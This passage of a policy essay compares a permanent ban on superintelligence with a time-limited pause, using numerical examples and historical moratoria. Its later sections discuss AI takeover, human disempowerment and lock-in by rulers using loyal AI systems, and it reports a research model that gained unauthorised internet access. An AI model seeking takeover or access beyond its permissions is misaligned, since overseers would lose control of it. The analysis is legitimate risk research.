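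These arguments are not enough to justify a permanent ban. Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, but engineers can still prove that a particular program does, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Developers would need to show only that the one superintelligence they meant to launch was safe. That might be impossible for today's systems, which nobody writes line by line, but Turing's proof does not show that it is. Yampolskiy's car example shows that safety and human control can conflict. This matters a great deal to people who want to remain in charge, but someone who would accept a trustworthy guardian could regard the aligned car as a success.

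If Yampolskiy is right, both kinds of option value disappear, because nobody would ever want to use the option to build and no discovery could change the decision. A small doubt brings some of the value back. Someone who is 90% convinced that control is impossible, and who expects a 50% chance of success if control is possible, would put the overall chance of success at 5%. In the numerical example, waiting to learn the truth before choosing is then worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30, or 33.5, compared with 30 for a permanent ban and 5 for building now.

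In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yampolskiy suggested a pause until developers had specific safety capabilities. He said the pause would become a permanent ban if he was right that they could never have them. His argument therefore supports a ban over such a pause only if later authorities might wrongly believe that developers had these capabilities.

### A future that is good enough

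H.F. asked why people could not accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. In H.F.'s imagined future, people remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years. Narrow AI hardly advances, medicine extends life only modestly, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. H.F. thought the best way to avoid a hostile AI was never to invent one, and that accepting ordinary human life would remove the temptation to try.

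The environmental writer Bill McKibben had made a similar case in *Enough* (2003), chiefly against the genetic engineering of children but also against advanced robotics. He thought that people in rich countries already had what they needed for meaningful lives, and that technologies for redesigning human beings would endanger it.

This argument raises the value of a future without superintelligence, which the numerical example sets at 30. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this value is 80 and success is still worth 100. At even odds, building now is worth 50, far less than the 80 from a ban. Waiting and learning whether it would succeed is worth 90, which is still better than a ban, but by 10 points instead of 35. With a 20% chance of success, the margin is 4 points. It disappears only for someone who thinks success would be no improvement.

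Many people would rate H.F.'s future far below 80. Bostrom would count its ordinary deaths as a large loss, and he expects the risk to civilisation from other powerful technologies to grow. But a ban on superintelligence need not lead to everything H.F. describes. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. If narrower AI could cure cancer or slow ageing, a future without superintelligence would be better than H.F. suggests, and people would give up less by accepting it.

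In January 2024, H.F. added a note to the post saying that permanently stalling technological progress was no longer a realistic option, though H.F. had no doubts about the values behind the argument.

### Binding later governments

Traeger's proof that option value cannot be negative assumes that a decision maker is free to ignore an extra option, but people do not always manage to. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer model people who prefer a shorter menu because a tempting item might make them choose badly, or make it an effort to choose well. For such people, an extra option can have negative value.

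The political theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of how people deal with this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax, and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Elster treats this technique, known as precommitment, as rational behaviour by someone who knows he will be irrational later.

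Supporters of a ban can say that a government in 2050 may be in Ulysses's position. A rival might seem close to a breakthrough, companies might promise enormous profits, and voters might be dying of diseases that superintelligence could cure. US president Donald Trump was already describing superintelligence as a contest in the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. A government under such pressure might persuade itself that a dangerous system was safe. If today's governments expect this, they have a reason to leave their successors no procedure for lifting the ban.

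The analogy with Ulysses has two weaknesses. The first is that a permanent ban would bind later generations who never agreed to it and who may know much more about AI than the people who imposed it. Elster himself came to doubt that the analogy applied to politics, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that the makers of constitutions often bind other people rather than themselves. The second is that Ulysses had good advice about exactly how the song would affect him, whereas nobody today knows that governments in 2050 will have worse judgment than present ones.

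Ulysses had his crew untie him once the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens, and he could not change that condition while he was under their influence. The equivalent for superintelligence is a pause with strict conditions for ending it, which one frightened government cannot waive.

### How likely the mistake has to be

The numerical example can show when distrust of later governments justifies a ban. Suppose that a pause costs nothing, never breaks down, and always ends with the facts about superintelligence available. If it would succeed, the authorities build it. If it would be catastrophic, they should refrain, but there is a chance e that they build it anyway. With s as the chance of success, the pause is worth

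100s + 30(1 − s)(1 − e)

At a 20% chance of success, the pause is worth 44 − 24e. A permanent ban is worth 30, so it is better only if e is above about 58%. At a 5% chance of success, the pause is worth 33.5 − 28.5e, and the threshold falls to about 12%.

| Chance of success | Value of the pause if nobody makes the mistake | Chance of the mistake above which a ban is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.7 | 2% |
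| 5% | 33.5 | 12% |
| 10% | 37 | 26% |
| 20% | 44 | 58% |
| 30% or more | 51 or more | None |

Pessimists therefore need only a little distrust of later governments to prefer a ban. Someone who puts the chance of success at 20% would prefer one only if they believed that later governments would, more often than not, build a superintelligence even when the available evidence showed it to be catastrophic. At 30% or higher, a ban is never the better choice, because even a government that was certain to build would do at least as well on average.

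A pause can require the same decision many times, so the total chance of error can reach 58% even if the chance in each decision is small. If the authorities have a 5% chance of wrongly lifting the prohibition in each decade, the total chance passes 12% within three decades and 58% after about 170 years. This is the best argument for a ban over a very long pause. It is weaker than it looks, because the calculation leaves out the 170 years of ordinary life that people would have before a catastrophe that late. The authorities could also replace the pause with a permanent ban if they became convinced that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

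The comparison so far assumes that a ban always holds. If it instead has a chance b of breaking, after which someone builds without knowing the facts, the ban is worth 30(1 − b) + 100sb. With a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of breaking, the ban is worth 27.5, and the threshold for e rises from 12% to 21%. If b is as large as e, the pause is better whatever the chance of success, unless the ban and the pause are both certain to fail. A government that would lift a pause despite strong evidence against doing so might also ignore a ban, so the argument for precommitment works only if the ban is harder to break or repeal than the pause. That depends partly on whether laws can bind later legislatures.

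A stricter pause may do better than either. Take a 20% chance of success and suppose that under loose rules the authorities have a 60% chance of building when they should not. The pause is worth 29.6, slightly less than a ban. Suppose that stricter rules, such as requiring several governments to agree, cut that chance to 10% but also make the authorities miss half of the cases in which building would succeed. The pause is then worth

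0.2 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 30) + 0.8 × 0.9 × 30 = 34.6

A permanent ban is the extreme version of a rule that allows superintelligence to be built only if a demanding condition is met. It would stop later governments from building superintelligence by mistake, but also from building it for good reason. Someone who distrusts those governments should first ask whether a demanding condition would restrain them enough.

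### Permanent stagnation as a catastrophe

The main objection to a permanent ban is that it might itself be an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom includes in this category extinction and any other event that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential for desirable development. One kind is permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach technological maturity. He defines maturity as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If superintelligence is feasible, a world that never builds it presumably falls short of maturity, however rich and peaceful it becomes.

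The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He argues that people might choose a future and still be wrong to choose it, and one of his examples is a world that gives up all further technological progress and so eventually falls victim to a natural disaster. A ban on superintelligence would not go that far, because people could still develop ways to deflect asteroids, for instance. Ord also estimates the total natural risk of existential catastrophe at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, so even a world that did give up progress would probably last a very long time.

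If stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction, a ban is much harder to justify. Suppose a future without superintelligence is worth 1 instead of 30. Even if later governments are certain to build superintelligence, a ban can then be better than a pause that does no harm in itself only if the chance of success is below 1%. Distrust of those governments no longer matters much, because they would be risking something of little value.

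Critics reply that this ranking assumes a particular ideal of humanity's purpose. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) argue that influential definitions of existential risk depend on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share. On this view, a civilisation that lived well on Earth for a million years could count as a catastrophe because it had not reached its technological limits. Someone who values ordinary human lives, friendships and traditions has no reason to score such a future at 1.

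The reply rebuts the claim that stagnation is obviously catastrophic, but it gives less support for making a ban permanent. Bostrom also argues in his 2013 paper that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve their ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. One can accept this argument without thinking that technological maturity is the goal of history. It applies equally to building superintelligence too soon, since that could also commit humanity to values it would later reject. A supporter of a permanent ban has to be confident either that no later generation could have good reason to choose differently, or that the danger of letting later generations choose is greater than the value of what they might discover.

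## Can a pause or a ban be lifted?

Supporters of a permanent ban fear that later governments would lift it too readily, while critics of a pause fear that governments would never lift it. In the numerical example's central case, a chance of permanence above 15% is enough to rule out a pause. Governments and scientists have halted other kinds of work, and those cases give some evidence of how such halts end.

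In 2023 Barnett, who now argues for accelerating AI, reviewed past moratoria and divided them into those that were soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He then estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a legal restriction on advanced AI that had no fixed end and delayed the technology by more than ten years.

Barnett's estimate is unsuitable as a value for q, the chance that a pause already in force becomes permanent. His range includes the chance that governments impose a restriction in the first place, and a restriction that ended after 15 years would also count towards it. He did not find it particularly plausible that a pause would prevent AI for ever.

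### How Barnett's examples turned out

| Moratorium | Barnett's class | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists replaced it with safety rules in 1975 |
| Some genetic tests sold to US consumers, 2013 | Soon lifted | The regulator allowed a first test in 2015 and more in 2017 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Soon lifted | The government lifted it in 2017 and imposed new limits from 2025 |
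| Nuclear weapons tests, 1958 | Lasting | It broke down in 1961, and a 1963 treaty then banned all but underground tests |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Lasting | Many countries still ban cloned babies, but some allow cloned embryos for research |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Lasting | They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |

Barnett also counts bans on editing the genes of human embryos among the lasting ones.

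The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most favorable precedent for a pause. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for more hazardous experiments. The people who had called for the pause wanted to do the experiments, and they wrote the rules for restarting them.

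Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The US government announced a pause on funding it on 17 October 2014. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after the health department had issued a framework for reviewing risky proposals. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reports that the framework was a condition for lifting the pause. The pause lasted 38 months even though a single government imposed it, wrote the framework and decided that the framework was good enough.

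The restrictions then came back, so Barnett's example of a pause that ended quickly now looks more like the start of a long dispute. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and that a 2026 policy banned federal funding for it. The ban covers seven kinds of experiment and seems to apply to every pathogen, not only those that might cause a pandemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

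His nuclear example is doubtful for the opposite reason. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The ban that lasted, the 1963 treaty, was narrower because it allowed underground tests.

Germany is Barnett's best example of a short pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut the oldest reactors and suspended, for three months, an extension of reactor lifetimes. That summer the parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. But Germany had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, and the extension was only months old. The moratorium gave an established anti-nuclear majority an opportunity to end nuclear power. A pause on AI runs a similar risk if many of its supporters want a ban, but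 the German case is weaker evidence that pauses become permanent by themselves.

### Whales and Antarctic minerals

The moratorium on commercial whaling is probably the closest precedent for a pause meant to last until the science improves. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the official text, said that the commission would make a full assessment "by 1990 at the latest" and then consider other limits. *The 'moratorium'*, the IWC's own history up to 2006, explains that this wording implied limits above zero for some stocks once scientists knew more.

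The commission's scientific committee spent over eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits, and the commission accepted it. But by then the members had agreed that an inspection system must also be in place. A working group began designing the system in 1994. Its members disagreed about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who should pay. Later they also argued about animal welfare and whaling for research.

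In 2004 the chair of the International Whaling Commission proposed a package that would end the moratorium on commercial whaling on a fixed day. For perhaps the first five years, countries could hunt whales only in their own waters. Several governments objected to linking the end of the moratorium to an agreement on inspections. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium, but it needed a three-quarters majority and lost by 23 votes to 29. In 2006 the commission's working group declared an impasse.

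The moratorium on commercial whaling has been in effect for 40 years, and supporters of whaling are still trying to lift it. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that a resolution opening a path back to commercial whaling failed at the commission's meeting in Hobart this autumn, where Grenada withdrew it on the last day.

Members had supported the whaling moratorium for different reasons. Some doubted the science behind the catch limits, and others thought that nobody should hunt whales at all. Better science could satisfy only the first group. Supporters of a pause on superintelligence would probably be similarly divided, because some think superintelligence is unsafe for now and others think it is unnecessary.

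Governments planned to regulate mining in Antarctica before they decided to ban it. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under controls. Australia and France turned against it in 1989, and in 1991 the treaty parties adopted the Madrid Protocol, which forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol came into force in January 1998. The ban has no expiry date, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*, although people often call it a 50-year ban.

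Until 2048, removing the ban takes the agreement of every consultative party, meaning the countries that take part in governing Antarctica. After that, any one of them can call a review conference. An amendment would then have to pass these tests:

- A majority of the parties must adopt it, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991.
- Three quarters of the consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of the 1991 states.
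- It must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether and how anyone may mine.

Each of the 1991 states would therefore keep a veto. But the protocol also lets parties withdraw. Under *Article 25*, reproduced by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, if an adopted amendment has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. The United States insisted on this clause during the negotiations. A country that blocks a widely supported amendment thus risks others leaving and mining under no rules.

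Nobody knows yet whether these provisions will work. The ban on Antarctic mining has also been easy to keep, because mining under the ice would be extremely expensive. A ban on superintelligence would forbid something that governments and companies already want badly.

### Who has to agree

The pauses that ended soon could all be lifted by the people who imposed them. American health officials could publish their framework without anyone else's consent. In the whaling commission, by contrast, each member could add its own condition, and members who opposed whaling gained from every delay.

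OpenAI's recent halt is an extreme example of a pause that is easy to lift. On 20 September 2026 the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

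The halt shows that a developer can stop, fix a particular fault and restart, but it is weak evidence about treaties. The same management made both decisions, no rival had to verify anything, and the company had strong commercial reasons to resume. The fault was also specific enough for engineers to know when they had fixed it. Two governments that halted development because they did not know how to align a superintelligence could not point to a comparable repair.

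Bostrom ranks pauses similarly. A pause in which a single company uses up its lead is the least likely to become permanent, and an international prohibition is the most likely. He also thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI.

### How much seven cases can prove

Barnett names three moratoria that ended quickly and, if Germany is included, four that lasted. Even if these seven were a random sample of comparable moratoria, the 95% confidence interval for the share that last would run from 18% to 90%.

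Barnett chose cases that people remember rather than a random sample, and a lasting ban is easier to remember than a halt that ended without trouble. Cloning and embryo editing raise such similar objections that they hardly count as two cases. The classification is also debatable. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium could go in the other column, and gain-of-function research is hard to place because restrictions on it returned.

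Nobody can observe that a pause is permanent. The whaling moratorium is 40 years old and could still end in 2028. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 15% of pauses become permanent would require 19 independent, comparable cases, none of them permanent, and no such set exists. Past cases help explain how prohibitions persist, but they are not enough to determine whether q is 5% or 25%.

### Why governments might keep a pause too long

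The condition for lifting a pause may be impossible to meet, as it is on some readings of the current proposals. Barnett thought that requiring proof of safety would create such a condition, because an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted that developers could meet it within decades. Governments can also meet the original condition and then face a new one, a less obvious danger that the whaling case illustrates.

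Stigma makes it risky even to ask whether a condition for lifting a pause or ban has been met. A politician who proposed allowing cloned babies, for example, would gain little and lose a lot. If a campaign for a pause convinced the public that superintelligence was monstrous, perhaps no one would be willing to present later evidence that it could be safe.

Some people would also come to depend on the prohibition. Barnett expected those who feared for their jobs to defend a pause, whatever its original purpose. Inspectors' careers would depend on it, and it would protect companies selling permitted AI from better competitors. These groups could help prolong the prohibition without being dishonest, just by finding the arguments for another few years of caution slightly more convincing than other people did.

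A long pause can also become more dangerous to end. If algorithms kept improving at the pre-pause rate that Carlsmith cites, four years into a pause developers could do with one data centre what took 64 at the start. Barnett argued that governments would foresee such a jump and hesitate to lift the pause, and that the delay would make the jump larger.

Bostrom also describes how officials could keep putting off the end of a pause, much as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water, because people often give far more weight to the present than to the near future. Suppose that lifting the pause does 10 units of immediate harm, through fear and political blame, that each year of delay adds 3, and that officials count any harm after the present year at half its value. Lifting the pause today does 10 units of harm. Lifting it next year seems to do half of 13, or 6.5, and lifting it in two years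 half of 16, or 8. They therefore decide to lift it next year, but when next year comes, the same calculation leads them to postpone again.

The pause can go on like this even if everyone is consistent. Officials are seldom very old or very ill, so it may suit them to wait a few decades. After that, a new generation of healthy officials will have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks that competition between several developers would probably prevent endless postponement. The risk is greater with one dominant power, or with an international body with wide discretion over timing, so the arrangement that best prevents reckless building may also be the most prone to procrastination.

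### An enforcement system that stays

The means of enforcing a pause could outlast the pause. Barnett argued that a prohibition lasting many decades would need something close to a world government and a global police state. He compared enforcing it to closing tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them, because a small country can profit by refusing to cooperate. A country that broke a ban on AI might gain far more.

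How intrusive the system has to be depends on what it must detect. Inspectors can look for AI chips, data centres and heavy use of electricity. But a few researchers with ordinary computers may develop better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks that a system able to rule out such secret research would quickly become "extremely scary", much more so than controls on chips.

Such a system could lead to lock-in, a situation that people can no longer change. Those in charge could use the same surveillance against anyone who wanted to replace them. The danger would be worse if they also ran the only authorised AI project. Carlsmith notes that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, so it does not gain the power it regulates. Rival states have no neutral body to do the same job, and whoever approves development may end up controlling the results.

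The formula for a pause that can fail leaves out the chance that the pause ends in a permanent tyranny. If the sturdy pause also has a 5% chance of ending that way, and such a future is worth 0, the value of the pause falls from 52.75 to about 49.9, slightly less than the value of building at once. These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative. A fair comparison would also reduce the value of building at once, because a company or government that won a race to superintelligence might establish a tyranny too.

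One critic replied to Barnett that states would give up a pause long before they accepted a police state. This is plausible, and it means that two of the main objections to a pause partly offset each other, because the easier a prohibition is to abandon, the less likely it is to become permanent and the more likely it is to end in reckless building. Barnett accepted that his argument could count against either the feasibility of a long pause or its consequences, but an opponent should not count it at full strength against both.

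### What brings prohibitions down

Even bans designed to be hard to repeal can end quickly. The United States wrote its prohibition of alcohol into the Constitution, so repeal required the consent of three quarters of the states. The ban took effect in January 1920 and ended in December 1933. Enforcement had been failing for years, and governments wanted the tax revenue from alcohol during the Depression.

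States can also leave a treaty without persuading anyone else. The treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences was of unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Countries have escaped the whaling moratorium in several ways. Norway objected to it and Iceland has a reservation, so both can hunt commercially, while Japan left the convention in 2019, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a retroactive objection, and resumed whaling in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

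Cheaper computing would weaken a prohibition on superintelligence even if no government changed its policy. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If a treaty made chips eleven times as expensive, that trend could cancel the increase in about a decade. He also thought that 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. That much computation cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Regulators can lower a threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction brings more ordinary computers under inspection.

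Rivalry between states adds to these pressures. Carlsmith doubts that a coalition could hold together for several decades, partly because a change of leadership in one country might break it. For the same reason, he expects attempts at restraint to be too imperfect to last, so never building superintelligence will not really be an option.

If Carlsmith is right, a permanent pause is unlikely, but this should give supporters of a pause little reassurance, because a prohibition can end in ways other than repeal after careful study. If it ends because a rival has cheated or computing has become too cheap to control, the likely result is a race, which counts toward r, the chance of reckless building, in the numerical example.

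### Permanent in law and permanent in fact

Legal wording is a poor guide to how long a prohibition lasts. Germany's nuclear moratorium was supposed to last three months, but the reactors it shut down never reopened. The US constitutional ban on alcohol had no end date and lasted less than 14 years. Regulation can also hold back a technology without a prohibition. Barnett points out that building nuclear power plants is legal in the United States, but strict regulation has helped keep capacity roughly flat since 1990.

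A prohibition can also remain in force while some people ignore or escape it. Some nations still kill whales, but the moratorium protects most of the animals it was meant to protect. A ban on superintelligence can't partly succeed in this way, because if one project builds it, the ban has failed for everyone. The ban would have to hold almost perfectly to be permanent in practice, so permanence is less likely than the whaling record suggests, and failures would be worse.

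A pause can do a lot of damage without being permanent. Take the sturdy pause, which is worth 57.5 if it survives, before the cost of delay. Suppose that it then continues for 40 years after people have learned all they are going to learn, and that each extra year forfeits 1% of what superintelligence would add to a future without it. The value falls to

30 + 0.99⁴⁰ × (57.5 − 30) = 48.4

This is less than the 50 from building at once. An unnecessary delay as long as the whaling moratorium would do about a third as much harm as a permanent ban. So even someone who thinks a pause or ban is very unlikely to be permanent should ask how long a pause might overrun. The answer matters much less to someone who gives most weight to the distant future, because they would put the yearly loss far below 1%.

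### Designing a pause that can end

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard. Carlsmith mentions expiry dates as a way to stop the institutions behind a pause from becoming entrenched. But the pause may then end before the danger does. Suppose that parties must vote to renew a pause every five years, and that each vote has a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. A pause that is needed for 30 years has a 59% chance of surviving the five votes required. If the parties vote every two years, it has to survive 14 votes, and the chance falls to 23%.

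Whether an expiry date is worth having depends on which failure it prevents and which it makes more likely. Suppose it changes the fragile pause by cutting the chance of permanence from 20% to 5% and raising the chance of reckless building from 10% to 20%:

| Value of reckless building | Without an expiry date | With an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as in the main example | 47.25 | 48.6 |
| 0, certain catastrophe | 44.25 | 42.6 |

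The expiry date is helpful in the first case and harmful in the second. Someone who expects a hurried project to kill everyone has good reason to prefer a pause that continues by default.

A restriction with an expiry date can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. When the term ended, the parties had to decide how long to extend it, and they extended it indefinitely.

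The voting rule can matter more than the date. In 2005, 23 members of the International Whaling Commission voted for Japan's proposal and 29 voted against. Lifting the moratorium takes three quarters of the votes, so it stayed. If renewing it had required three quarters, the same vote would have ended it. The comparison is rough, because some members may have disliked Japan's particular scheme more than whaling. But it shows how much power a minority has when the default is on its side. A simple majority rule would give neither side that advantage, though it could let a prohibition start and stop with each change of government.

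Scheduled reviews are less drastic than expiry dates because the restriction stays in force if the review is late. That also makes them easy to ignore. The whaling commission had a review deadline of 1990, and its members are still arguing. A scheduled review worked better in Australia, which banned all forms of human cloning in 2002 and ordered an independent review within three years. In 2006, after the review, parliament allowed scientists to create cloned embryos for research and kept the ban on cloned babies. The reviewers reported to one legislature that could act alone, whereas a review of an AI treaty would go to governments that might each have a veto.

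Negotiators could also follow the Antarctic model and require replacement rules before the prohibition ends, so that development doesn't suddenly become unregulated. For AI, the replacement could be the stage-by-stage approval that Carlsmith recommends. But any country that wants to keep the ban could block the replacement. The Antarctic model puts pressure on such a country by allowing parties to leave if ratification stalls. That would work badly for superintelligence, because a single departure could start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

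The last safeguard is to keep safety research going, so that there is something to review. Carlsmith criticises plans that concentrate on stopping AI and leave restarting for later. But research exemptions are a familiar loophole. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for science, and Japan used them until 2019. The Antarctic ban also exempts scientific research, and the Daily Maverick (2024) has mapped the seismic surveys Russia has carried out there since the ban took effect. An AI laboratory with a safety licence would need powerful chips and capable systems, and some of its discoveries would help anyone trying to build superintelligence in secret. Closing such laboratories would make the pause easier to police but remove most of what people could hope to learn from waiting.

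## Can building superintelligence be undone?

A ban on superintelligence lasts only as long as people keep enforcing it. Undoing a superintelligence might be much harder, depending on what went wrong. AI researchers often express the danger as a single number, p(doom), their guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. When choosing between building and waiting, it helps to separate four outcomes: a launch could kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, put a small group in charge of everyone else, or release copies and know-how that nobody can recall.

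### Human extinction

Extinction would be final, but it requires everyone to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that this claim needs a separate argument, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could stop the disaster and why no group would survive it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND Corporation scientist argues that killing everyone would not be easy. The strongest reply is that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a pandemic, might seek out survivors.

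A collapse that left some people alive would be permanent only if they could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki note that survivors would need to rebuild only enough to give humanity a viable future, which would not require recreating today's institutions or technologies.

Human extinction might not be the end of civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance of another species eventually building a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Together these guesses imply about a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. That may console someone who cares only whether civilisation exists somewhere, but humanity still could not reverse its decision.

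### People alive but no longer in control

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with every realistic way of regaining it. People might still be healthy and rich. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems and lose the ability to take them back. Delegation is reversible as long as people keep the right to decide and have both something to replace the AI with and institutions that can change the arrangement.

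After a sudden takeover, humanity's loss of control would be permanent if the AI stayed more powerful than people and never chose to hand power back. This could happen even if its values changed over the centuries. The changes might favour people, but people would have no way to direct them.

This outcome is not always as bad as extinction. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing society on Earth and control the resources beyond the solar system. Such a takeover could be as permanent as extinction, but few people would give it a value of 0, the value of a catastrophe in the numerical example.

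### Lasting rule by a small group

People lose control of AI when developers fail to make it do what they want, but even if developers succeed, a small group could use AI to take control of everyone else. MacAskill describes research on how leaders could stage a coup with AI systems that were personally, and perhaps secretly, loyal to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

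No dictatorship so far has come close to being permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual reasons dictatorships end. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

| What has weakened or ended past regimes | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
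| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems do not age, and better medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution could restrict inventions, and eventually there would be few left to make |
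| Rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

Ageing may limit dictators' rule less than it seems to. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

They then describe how an institution could keep its aims for millions of years. It would first have to record them in enough detail to apply them to situations its founders never imagined. The institution could store an AI that understood the founders' wishes and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new moral dilemma.

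The institution would also have to keep the stored copies intact. Suppose it keeps five in different parts of the world. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost on any given day, and the institution replaces lost copies by the next day. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. A worldwide attack could still destroy all five at once, because those losses would not be independent.

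Keeping the working AI systems loyal is harder, since they have to learn about the world and learning might change their values. The institution could often reset them to an earlier state, have systems that had learned less supervise those that had learned more, and settle difficult questions by a majority vote among many copies. Finally, the institution would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. If AI systems far outnumbered people, it might even be able to assign one to watch each person.

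Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and that somebody has solved the alignment problem. They think a relatively easy solution would be enough, because a dominant institution could make do with AI of roughly human ability and, with no competitors, could use slow and expensive methods. They are fairly sure that it could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out every possible cause of drift. They claim only that a society could be stable for that long.

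### Doubts about permanent rule

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality does not produce stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software decays too. He also doubts that one power would take over the world, and expects any that did to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

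His doubt about a takeover is the more serious objection, because most of the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* would be unavailable without a dominant power. The comparison with firms is less convincing, since no firm can run a fresh copy of its founder to check whether it has strayed. A regime that lasted a billion years would be permanent in practice.

An institution could also preserve its values perfectly and still misapply them. For example, a clever but mistaken argument might persuade its AI systems to do something the founders would have hated. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid philosophical inquiry, or even halt all technological progress. This might work, but rulers who wanted to explore the universe or improve their own ideas would have to give up much of what they wanted power for.

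Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent permanent rule might therefore come well before anyone could see that the rule was permanent. Eventually the rulers might not need to suppress dissent, because they could design new generations, human or artificial, to support them.

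Such a society would not quite fit the usual idea of lock-in as a situation that nobody can change, because people in power might be able to change it and simply never want to. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore counts an important feature of the future as locked in if an observer would be very uncertain about it before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

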